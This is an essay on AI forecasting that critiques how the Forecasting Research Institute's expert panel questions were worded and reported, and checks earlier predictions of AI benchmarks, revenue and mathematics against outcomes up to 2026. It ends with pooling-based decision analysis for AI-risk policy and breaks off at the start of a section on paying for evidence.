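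The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, their median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The condition matters to anyone who quotes 2050. If we treat the medians as one person's forecast, the overall chance of AGI is 20% by 2039 and 40% (0.8 × 50%) by 2050. It reaches 50% around 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%.

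Even so, the superforecasters seem to expect AGI much sooner than superforecasters did in 2022. Those in the 2022 tournament gave about a 20% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm AGI's existence by 2050, while the new forecasts imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047. The definitions, the judges and many of the forecasters differ, but the change is large enough to suggest that nine months is a short time in which to look for updating.

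The panel's date is still about twenty years later than the Metaculus median for general AI, which in October 2026 was November 2030. The panel's definition leaves out robots, which should make it easier to meet, but it covers every non-physical occupation, while Metaculus uses four tests. The panel's date also depends on when most panellists will say the definition has been met. One panellist who expected rapid progress predicted that "public perception will remain divided regardless of actual capabilities", because AI would keep making odd mistakes. If experts are also divided, it could take years after a system meets the definition for most of the panel to agree that it does.

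The institute also asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040. The panel's 2025 rationales had already named many possible factors. Panellists who expected fast progress cited larger models, more computing power, heavy investment and AI that improves itself. The limitations panellists listed included invented facts, shallow reasoning outside mathematics and coding, a lack of long-term memory, difficulty generalising, and an inability to keep learning on the job.

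Two common reasons for expecting slow progress, weak robotics and slow adoption, hardly apply to this definition, because the AGI it describes does no physical work and only has to be on sale. A panellist who forecast a modest effect on society by 2040 because companies change slowly could therefore expect AGI by 2035 without contradiction. Electricity and chips still matter, since they affect the cost of running the system and how quickly developers can improve it.

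## What "23% for rapid progress" meant

The panel's date for AGI depends on when most panellists will say that AGI exists. One of its earlier headline figures also depended on what panellists would later say. In November 2025, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that AI in 2030 would most closely resemble a scenario of rapid progress. The institute had asked the experts to predict how panellists would vote in 2030, not how likely rapid progress was, but the report's main text didn't make this clear. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* presented the figure as the odds that experts gave to technology leaders' fast timeline.

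### Three scenarios and a vote

Respondents first read more than two pages describing what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of AI | Capable assistant | Effective collaborator | Rival to the best people, and sometimes better |
| Software | Does about half of freelance jobs that take an experienced person 8 hours | Does almost all freelance jobs of up to 5 days | No freelance engineer can outperform it |
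| Research | Writes good literature reviews, but people make the breakthroughs | Makes rapid but incremental advances, with human assistants | Does years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that publishers could release after normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do both in any American home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |

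The scenarios described what AI could do, regardless of how many people used it. An ability counted if a system could do the task about as reliably as a professional, at a cost no higher than the professional's salary.

Forecasters estimated what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as "best matching the general level of AI progress". The institute will resolve the question in December 2030 by asking the panel, or another with a similar mix of experts, to choose.

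On average, experts expected 23% of panellists to choose "rapid" and 28% to choose "slow", which leaves 49% for "moderate". The median answer for "rapid" was 20%, and the middle half of answers ran from 10% to 30%. Superforecasters' average for "rapid" was 14%, and the public's was 26%.

Murphy and colleagues gave the exact wording of the question in an appendix but described the question differently elsewhere. They wrote in a footnote that participants had given the probability that panellists would choose each scenario, and in the summary that participants had forecast what the average panellist would say. In the main text, they reported the answers as the chance that each scenario would be the closest match.

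### The closest of three

Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out the first problem within days, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). Respondents had to divide 100% among three scenarios and couldn't answer "none of these", even though the closest scenario may still be a poor description.

One panellist, for example, expected rapid progress in most areas but only moderate progress in robotics. That person could vote for "rapid" in 2030 without believing that robots could fix the plumbing in any home. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that the rapid scenario will be the closest match and a 5% chance that everything in it will come true. Quoting the 30% without the words "closest match" makes it seem that the forecaster considers the full scenario six times as likely as they do.

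The white paper included the phrase "most closely mirrors" when it gave the 23%. The institute's announcement on the forum left out those words and reported a 23% chance of a scenario with prize-worthy novels and new cures for cancer. Bouchard's criticism applies most strongly to the announcement.

### Vote shares and probabilities

Bouchard later added a more serious criticism, that the 23% might not be a probability. If an election model predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning could be 80% or 90%, depending on how accurate the polls are. In the same way, a panellist who is nearly certain that 30% will choose "slow" and one who is only fairly confident of it both enter 30%.

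The pseudonymous blogger titotal took up the argument and worked through the mathematics. An invented forecaster, Leila, shows the problem. She gives a 60% chance to a world in which 10% of panellists choose "rapid", and a 40% chance to a world in which 90% do. Her answer depends on how she reads the question:

| What Leila takes the question to mean | Her answer for "rapid" |
|---|---|
| How likely is the world in which most panellists choose "rapid"? | 40% |
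| What share of panellists will choose "rapid", on average across both worlds? | 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 90% = 42% |
| Which share is the most likely? | 10% |

The question is literally about a share, so 40%, a probability, is the wrong kind of answer, even though it is what most readers want to know. Whether 42% or 10% is better depends on the scoring rule. The institute uses squared error, which makes the average share, 42%, the best answer. If Leila enters 10%, she has a 60% chance of being exactly right and a 40% chance of being off by 80 points, for an expected penalty of 0.4 × 80² = 2,560. If she enters 42%, the expected penalty is 0.6 × 32² + 0.4 × 48² = 1,536. If the institute used absolute error instead, 10% would be better, with an expected error of 32 points compared with 38.4 for 42%.

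So Leila's best answer is a share that she is sure won't happen, because she expects either 10% or 90%. Her answer is close to her probability of 40% only because that probability is near the middle, so the mix-up can matter more for other probabilities. If she gave the second world a 10% chance, her best answer would be 18% (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90%), almost twice her probability. If every expert saw the panel as Leila does and answered the literal question correctly, the published average of 23% would correspond to an average probability of about 16%.

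Under other assumptions about how the panel will vote, a forecast of 23% could reflect very different beliefs about whether "rapid" will win. A forecaster who is certain that exactly 23% will choose "rapid" and that most of the others will choose "moderate" sees no chance of "rapid" winning. But with three options, "rapid" can win with little more than a third of the votes. A forecaster who sees a 65% chance that "rapid" wins narrowly with 35% of the votes, and a 35% chance that it gets none, also expects a share of about 23%, but thinks "rapid" will probably win.

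Bouchard also compared the question to asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a particular Icelandic volcano has erupted. The answer will be close to 0% or 100%, so Bouchard reasoned that someone who thinks an eruption 51% likely should enter 100%, and someone who thinks it 49% likely should enter 0%. Under squared-error scoring, they should instead enter 51% and 49%, because the expected share equals the probability when the experts are sure to agree and to be correct. The institute's way of reporting would therefore have worked only in cases like this one, and panellists judging AI progress in 2030 are unlikely to be unanimous.

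### What respondents thought they were answering

The answers could be converted into probabilities if everyone had read the question the same way and had also said how they expected the panel to behave. titotal thinks many respondents gave their own probability of rapid progress, or the chance that "rapid" would win the vote. The full question ran to three and a half pages, mostly about the scenarios, and the report's writers had mixed up the versions. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said on the forum that he had misread the question.

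The written rationales support the same reading. One panellist justified a high forecast by giving AGI "a roughly ~35% chance" by the end of 2030, and another gave 2030 as their own median date for AGI. Both were explaining what they thought would happen to AI, not how panellists would vote. But the panellist who expected public perception to stay divided whatever AI could do was at least thinking about people's judgements. These are a few published examples out of hundreds, so they can't show how common each reading was.

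The instructions added to the confusion by telling respondents to choose the scenario that "best represents your views", although the question was about other people's choices. But the text ended by explaining that the institute would survey the panel in 2030, so a careful reader could have worked out what to predict.

Misreading may also have affected the comparison between groups. This was one of the few questions on which the public seemed to expect faster progress than the experts did. But the public's 26% could partly reflect confusion, because people who don't know how to answer a question with three options may split their 100% fairly evenly, which would push the average for "rapid" towards 33%.

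### How slow the slow scenario was

Bouchard's original complaint was about the scenarios themselves. The slow one already described what Bouchard considered AGI or nearly AGI, and someone who expected AI to stall had no lower option to choose. Labeling that much progress "slow" could also have anchored respondents, leading them to treat it as the least that would happen.

Bouchard's evidence is mostly about household robots. In late 2025, the Metaculus median for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032, and a Morgan Stanley analyst known for optimism about robots expected a humanoid one to take about another decade. The comparison isn't exact, because the Metaculus question has many requirements missing from the slow scenario, which needs robots to manage only two chores in some homes. Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching the abilities in the slow scenario by 2030 at well under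 1 in 1,000. That guess covered the whole list of abilities, but the forecasting question asked only for the closest match. Most of the list was also about software, research and writing.

One of the report's authors, replying in a personal capacity, said that some respondents took the opposite view and thought the slow scenario had already happened. If so, the 28% for "slow" included people who expected AI to stall, people who expected the progress described, and people who thought that progress had already happened. The white paper's summary treated them as one group and described the slow scenario as progress levelling off near 2025 abilities, but the scenario respondents had read described much more capable AI.

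Nobody knows how much the scenarios shifted the answers. In the surveys of AI researchers, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the forecast date by decades, an effect found only because the surveys included both questions. The institute published results for only one version of the scenario question. A second version, with AI stalling as the lowest scenario, would show whether experts chose "moderate" partly because it was in the middle.

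### What the institute defended and corrected

The report's author accepted the criticism about the closest match and promised to add the missing words. The author defended the scenarios by saying that the question was meant for the middle of the range, not the extremes, and that other questions covered more of it. More scenarios would have taken longer to read, and tired respondents give worse answers. This is a reasonable defence of having only three scenarios, but it doesn't explain why the lowest one couldn't have been lower.

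At first the author also defended reporting the answers as probabilities, because the question would be settled intersubjectively, by what a panel later said. That argument works if forecasters give the chance that the panel will choose "rapid" and the panel is a good judge of what has happened. It doesn't apply if they predict the share of the panel that will choose "rapid", because that share isn't a probability.

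titotal then discussed the problem with two of the report's authors, Connacher Murphy and Ezra Karger. They gave three defences of asking about the panel at all:

- In 2030 people may still disagree about which scenario came true, so nobody could score a direct question about rapid progress. A vote has a result, which lets the institute compare forecasters' accuracy.
- The panel as a whole is more trustworthy than any one member. Karger imagined a stubborn expert, Bob, who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Bob's prediction of what his peers will say is more useful than his own opinion.
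- The error had little effect on the report, which had five main findings, each with several pieces of evidence.

A reader of titotal's post suggested another advantage, that people may be more candid when predicting others' answers than when giving their own.

These reasons justify including a question about the panel, but not leaving out the direct one. One forecaster may think that rapid progress has an even chance and that the panel will recognise it. Another may think that panellists vote more or less at random. Both could put the chance of a "rapid" verdict at 50%, and a reader could not tell their views apart. titotal would have asked each expert for their own probabilities, then for the chance that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice, and then for the share of panellists who would agree if the expert was right. The institute could score the last two. Leila would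 have answered 40%, 40% and 90%, and a reader would have known what she believed about AI and how much she trusted the panel.

Karger's point about the size of the error is partly fair. The finding that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies doesn't depend on the 23%. The median expert also expected white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between the start of 2025 and the end of 2030, while Elon Musk had endorsed a prediction that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. But only a handful of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general, and the announcement cited this one twice, so someone who took a single number from the report could easily have chosen the 23%.

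By early December the institute had corrected the white paper and the announcement. In the new wording, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The number is the same, but the description now matches the question the institute asked. The correction can't show which question each respondent answered, so titotal thinks the result will always need a caveat.

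The Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 AGI question avoids one of these problems, because the answer is the probability of one definite result, not a share of votes. But the question doesn't ask panellists whether they expect to agree with the majority.

### "The most bullish group"

A summary with correct numbers can also mislead. In February 2026 the institute summarised its fifth survey, on when AI would beat a superforecaster baseline on ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. The summary called superforecasters "the most bullish group on automated forecasting progress".

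Good Judgment objected that many of the superforecasters who gave early dates had also argued that the result wouldn't mean much. The full report gave their reasons, which the summary left out. AI does well on questions about topics with plenty of data, such as weather, sport and finance, and the benchmark has many of these. It does worse on geopolitics, where data are sparse. The human baseline also came from a single exercise in 2024, and AI systems answer different questions from the human forecasters, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

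Another reason for an early date was luck. The benchmark tests several systems every two weeks, and one respondent expected that one of them would eventually pass by chance. If 20 systems are each slightly worse than the baseline and each has an independent 5% chance of scoring above it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A forecaster who reasons this way should give an early date even if they expect AI forecasting to hardly improve.

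Not all the superforecasters thought the test favoured AI. One expected the last bit of improvement to be "brutally hard", because a system has to know when not to be confident and cope with many odd types of question.

The omission was less serious than the error about the 23%, since the medians were correct and the summary mentioned the debate over the milestone's significance. But "bullish" describes an attitude to AI, and the survey asked only for a date. A superforecaster could answer 2028 for the benchmark and still expect people to forecast difficult geopolitical questions better than AI for many years afterward.

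## Forecasts checked against events

By December 2026, the outcomes of some of these forecasts were known. Most forecasters had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and superforecasters were often further off than domain experts. But most forecasters had rightly expected that AI would have changed the wider economy little by then.

### Four AI questions from 2022

In September 2025 the institute behind the 2022 tournament published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scored the 38 questions that had answers by then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a summary of that report, gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

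| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups forecast the Olympiad result badly. If the question is scored as yes-or-no, the superforecasters' 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% gets 0.84, both far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would get.

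The experts gave every result at least twice the probability that the superforecasters gave it. If the four results were independent, the experts' forecasts would fit the outcomes about 65 times better (the product of the four ratios). But all four depended on language models improving quickly, so the evidence in the experts' favour is closer to the ratio for a single question, which ranges from about 2 to 4.

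On green technology, by contrast, both groups overestimated progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. If experts generally expect more change than superforecasters do, that would have helped them on AI and hurt them on climate, which fits the two groups' similar accuracy overall.

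Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't beat extending the trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, though predicting no change would have worked very badly for AI.

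When the institute compared people's accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of various catastrophes by 2100, every correlation was close to zero. The scores therefore don't show whether the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI or the experts' 3% is the better estimate. The test is weak, though, because the settled questions cover hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI. The questions due in 2030 should be more informative. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

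Superforecasters had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks before, in contests that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023 on benchmarks such as MATH. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margins, and did so again in the second year, when machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved. Metaculus forecasters and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated. But an analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that participants in an earlier Metaculus tournament also underestimated benchmark scores, and that they overestimated computing power, publication counts and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

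### The panel's near-term forecasts

The standing expert panel started three years after the tournament, when fast progress in language models was already clear, but its forecasts for 2026 were still mostly too low. The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025, and in October 2026 he compared his own and other people's forecasts with what had happened. The table combines his review with the institute's reports.

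| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming benchmark | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| FrontierMath, very hard problems with checkable answers | Todd, higher than most panellists: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, in METR's tests | By end of 2026: experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
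| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The programming result is the least reliable in the table because the set had only 15 problems, so each was worth nearly seven percentage points. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that when the panel answered, the four best models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems in total. The new model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, solved five. A model that solves a third of such problems on average would score about 20% to 45% on most sets of 15. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 higher, at 53%, so luck is unlikely to explain the panel's whole error.

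When the Forecasting Research Institute sent out the survey on 20 April 2026, the record task length was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of December, which means growth of about 3.2-fold a year. In 2025 one panellist had read METR's data as showing growth of between fourfold and tenfold, so the median expert expected a slowdown. While the survey was still open, METR's result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model already accounted for most of the forecast increase. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year, and in October he still thought that was on track.

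Errors in revenue forecasts are harder to attribute to test design. Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence within three years, put the largest AI company's annual revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was actually about $65 billion.

### A crowd that was close on 2025

Not every crowd was too low. AI Digest, a group that publishes explanations of AI, recruited 421 people through its newsletter and social media to forecast AI progress in 2025. About half of them expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their medians with the results:

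| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software fixes | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
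| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. Their success on FrontierMath is a little less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey. They also forecast only one year ahead, while the tournament's participants forecast three.

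In the survey, participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest. The two groups were about equally accurate, though those who expected it later were slightly more accurate. A person can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is decades away if they doubt that the benchmarks measure what matters.

The revenue forecast was low by nearly half, partly because the survey quoted an outdated OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the three companies' true starting point at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold from the number in the survey. The same growth from the right starting point gives about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for less than half of the $14.4 billion shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold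 in a year, which hardly anyone had expected.

### Mathematics

The largest error was about mathematics. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved one by 2025.

The expert panel answered a similar question in August and September 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. On Metaculus, the median forecast for when AI would solve a Millennium problem by itself and publish the proof in a journal was December 2035, but only 17 people had made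 forecasts (*When will AI solve a Millennium Problem*, 2024).

A quarter of the experts on the panel put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less. Those with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. Those with low forecasts mostly ignored this or attributed it to corporate publicity. One quoted the Clay institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

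AI had just reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad, and the two sides disagreed about what that meant. A mathematician on the panel argued that Olympiad problems take gifted school students an afternoon and need only known techniques, while someone can spend an entire career on a Millennium problem without solving it. Others thought language models could combine known methods but not invent the new concepts that a Millennium problem would need. The optimists answered that mathematics suits AI unusually well because proofs can be checked, and that some Millennium problems are suited to numerical exploration.

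Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel's reports, explained his forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Under the question's rules, AI would "substantially assist" if five mathematicians in the field would agree that its contribution was original and important, and that people probably couldn't have produced it without AI. A problem would count as "solved" only when the Clay institute said so, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. Because a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by 2027, Mayland gave only a 2% chance for 2027. The only Millennium Prize Problem solved so far, the Poincaré conjecture, took seven years from publication to the award.

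He then looked for a base rate. One problem solved in 25 years seemed too high, since the problems are much older than the prize. He estimated that they had been around for about 100 years on average, with one of them solved. He was unsure how relevant benchmarks were. He also noted that problems that are hard for people can be easy for AI, so his own sense of their difficulty might mislead him.

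The remaining judgement was mostly about whether to believe Hassabis. Mayland took the claim seriously enough to give 40% for 2030, about twice the median forecast of both the experts and the superforecasters, and 80% for 2040. He thought he was more likely to be underestimating progress than overestimating it, because the AI that DeepMind was using wouldn't get worse.

Progress was faster than even Mayland had forecast. On 8 September 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions (Willison, 2026). Hassabis's forecast of the timing was off by about two months, though the solution came from a rival company.

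Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, made accusations against OpenAI the same day and hurriedly published related results. He had been working with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that the two had made slow progress for most of a year, and that they used Claude and OpenAI's Codex to work through an approach that two other mathematicians had pioneered. They had a strikingly similar solution to one part of the problem but had not proved the whole. The dispute hardly affects the forecasting question, because AI played a major part in both sides' work.

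AI had therefore solved a Millennium problem less than two years after a survey that put such a result about 30 years away. By October, according to Todd, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems. Almost nobody had predicted this. One exception was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who made his forecast in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed it as "pure fantasy".

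Yet the forecasters who gave low numbers for 2027 will probably score well. Two years from September 2026 is September 2028, so the Clay institute can't award the prize in time, and the question should settle as No. Todd calls his 7% for December 2027 "woefully off", but under the panel's rules it would earn a Brier score of about 0.005, close to perfect. Mayland's 2% would score even better, as he expected, since he based the number on the fine print and not on what he thought AI could do.

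The same rule makes the panel's 20% for 2030 hard to interpret. To count by the end of 2030, a solution would have to appear by the end of 2028 and win acceptance quickly. A panellist might reach 20% by giving AI a 25% chance of finding a solution in time and the institute an 80% chance of recognising it by 2030. Another might give AI 80% and the institute 25%. The first badly underestimated AI, while the second was right about AI but doubted that the institute would recognise a solution by 2030. The rationales suggest that the panel included both kinds of forecaster, but not how many of each.

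That excuse does not apply to the researchers' forecast of 2054 or to Todd's mistake as he describes it. He had assumed there might be a large gap between answering difficult questions with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. Many panellists with low forecasts had argued the same thing. It was a reasonable position in 2025, though no benchmark tested it.

### Why the forecasts were low

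Todd traces his errors to two habits. The first was falling back on the older, slower trend. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the two.

The leading score on Epoch AI's benchmark index has risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. A forecaster who expects a rate halfway between the two would predict 45% faster progress, or about 2.2 years of progress at the old pace over 18 months. If the faster trend holds, the true figure will be 2.85 years, about eight months more than forecast. The shortfall would be larger if progress kept accelerating, a possibility Todd says he gave too little weight.

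Splitting the difference can be reasonable when the evidence is thin, and it would have worked better if progress had slowed. One miss like this is weak evidence of bias, but forecasters had also guessed too low in Steinhardt's contests and on the AI questions from 2022, and unbiased forecasters should sometimes guess too high.

The second habit was thinking about benchmark scores in percentage points. Todd points out that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, and he had treated it as if it led from 10% to 12%. For scores that can't pass 100%, the odds from the start of this reference give a better version of the same idea. Suppose the odds that a system solves a problem double every few months. Its score then goes:

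2% → 4% → 8% → 14% → 25% → 40% → 57% → 72% → 84%

The first doubling adds two points. A forecaster who expects each of the next seven doublings to add two points as well will forecast about 18% by the end, not 84%.

FrontierMath followed a similar pattern. The best score rose from 2% to about 41% during 2025. Using only the 2025 figures, a forecaster who added points at the same rate would have predicted 68% by mid-September 2026, and one who multiplied the odds at the same rate would have predicted 89%. The actual score was 94%, so the second forecast would have been fairly close.

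The method doesn't always work. Some of AI Digest's forecasters expected a score of about 90% on SWE-bench Verified, arguing that scores approach the maximum quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. The score was 72% when o3 came out and rose only to 81% in a year. Epoch AI couldn't fully explain the slowdown. Flawed questions probably don't account for it, since separate analyses put their share at 5% to 10%.

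Todd thinks he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts have been more accurate since, though this is his own assessment and covers less than a year. Neither mistake explains why superforecasters did worse than experts. A plausible reason is that superforecasters usually start from how often things have happened before. Most things they forecast change slowly, and in the tournament this method worked well on nearly everything except AI.

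### Where caution was right

Todd agreed with most forecasters that AI wouldn't have large effects on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't. This counts in the forecasters' favour, but a planner can learn little from it about who is right on takeoff, because someone who expects an intelligence explosion in 2029 and someone who expects none this century could both have predicted an ordinary economy in 2026. Todd thought AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, yet wrote that most of the economy would carry on much as normal for a while.

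Some forecasts were also too high. AI Digest's participants expected more than three times as much public concern about technology as there was, partly because some thought job losses would alarm people. Todd thinks his median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2026 may also turn out too high.

The scenario *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its numerical predictions with events and found that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026. Both helped write the scenario, but Todd's figure of 70% to 90% is similar.

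*AI 2027* describes a takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence that takes place over 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate that at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The same calculation at 75%, counting from the scenario's publication in April 2025, gives roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. They expected the real dates to be later because growth in computing power and staff should slow, unless AI's own contribution to research makes up for it. The calculation also assumes the scenario's order of events, and nothing so far has tested the later steps.

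Company leaders were also too optimistic, but only slightly. According to Todd, a listener who took their predictions for the next six months as predictions for the next six to 18 months would have done well. Hassabis's remark about a Millennium problem fits this rule, but the rule is generous, since almost any forecast that came true within three times the predicted period would fit it too.

The AI researchers had a better record before 2022. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the milestones that 352 of them forecast in 2016 and found that by 2023 only one outcome had fallen outside their 90% ranges. They had been confident that AI would beat people at the video game Angry Birds, and it hadn't. The essay's assessment would have been admiring if not for the 2022 survey.

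Carlini (2025), a computer security researcher, asked his readers for 90% ranges on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, such as the value of the leading companies. He found that both optimists and sceptics gave ranges that were too narrow. It was too early to grade the forecasts, but conflicting ranges can reveal overconfidence before anyone knows the answer. If 60 of 100 readers put a company's value between $1 trillion and $3 trillion, and the other 40 put it between $4 trillion and $9 trillion, at least 40 will be wrong whatever happens, when only about ten should be. Raising every forecast would have corrected most of the benchmark errors of 2025, but it would not make narrow ranges wider.

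## Using a divided forecast in a decision

Planners have to act before anyone knows which forecasters are right about the largest risks. The 2023 debate left them with two estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100, 20% from the concerned camp and 0.12% from the sceptics. A planner who wants one number has to pool them. The arithmetic mean is 10.1%, while the geometric mean of odds gives only 1.7%:

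pooled odds: √(0.25 × 0.0012) = 0.0173

pooled probability: 0.0173 / 1.0173 = 1.7%

### One precaution, opposite decisions

Suppose a group of governments could delay the most powerful AI systems by a year. The delay would cost $4 trillion in lost output and remove a tenth of the risk of catastrophe. The governments value avoiding the catastrophe at $1,000 trillion. If the risk is p, the delay is worth p × 0.1 × $1,000 trillion, which is more than it costs when p is above 4%.

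| Estimate used | Risk | Value of the delay | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned camp | 20% | $20 trillion | +$16 trillion |
| Arithmetic mean | 10.1% | $10.1 trillion | +$6.1 trillion |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | $1.7 trillion | −$2.3 trillion |
| Sceptics | 0.12% | $0.12 trillion | −$3.9 trillion |

The two pooled estimates fall on opposite sides of 4%, so the planner's choice depends on the pooling rule.

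If the planner thinks that one camp is reasoning well and the other badly, but can't tell which, the risk is the arithmetic mean of the two forecasts, weighted by the chance that each camp is right. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if both camps are trying to estimate the same thing and their errors are as likely to multiply the odds by ten as to divide them by ten. The camps in 2023 differed mainly in how they reasoned, which seems closer to the first case.

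Giving the camps equal weight is also a choice. The delay is worthwhile if the planner gives the concerned camp a weight of at least 20% when using the arithmetic mean, or at least 66% when using the geometric mean of odds.

### Planning for each camp's world

Planners can also keep the forecasts separate and ask how a policy would work under each camp's forecast. Governments already plan this way without probabilities. UK officials use scenarios to stress-test policies, and *AI Scenarios 2030*, the latest set from the Government Office for Science, warns that its scenarios "are not predictions".

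Suppose the governments have a third option. They could spend $0.3 trillion now on the laws and inspectors that a delay would need, and impose the delay later only if evidence shows that the concerned camp is right. Waiting would halve the delay's benefit. These are the gains and losses in trillions of dollars:

| Option | If the concerned camp is right | If the sceptics are right |
|---|---|---|
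| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Delay now | +16 | −3.9 |
| Prepare, and delay only if the evidence supports it | +5.7 | −0.3 |

Preparing is the best choice for a planner who thinks the concerned camp has a 5% to 26% chance of being right. Below that range, the best choice is to do nothing, and above it, to delay now.

A planner who gives the concerned camp a 10% chance of being right has a pooled estimate of 2.1%. That is too low to justify the delay, but preparing still has an expected gain of $0.3 trillion. If every forecaster had said 2.1%, preparing would waste the money, because there would be no disagreement for later evidence to settle. The planner therefore needs to know how the crowd is divided as well as its average forecast.

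Scenarios without probabilities have the opposite problem, because a planner could read the whole table and still not know whether to give the first column a weight of 2% or 50%.

### Paying for evidence

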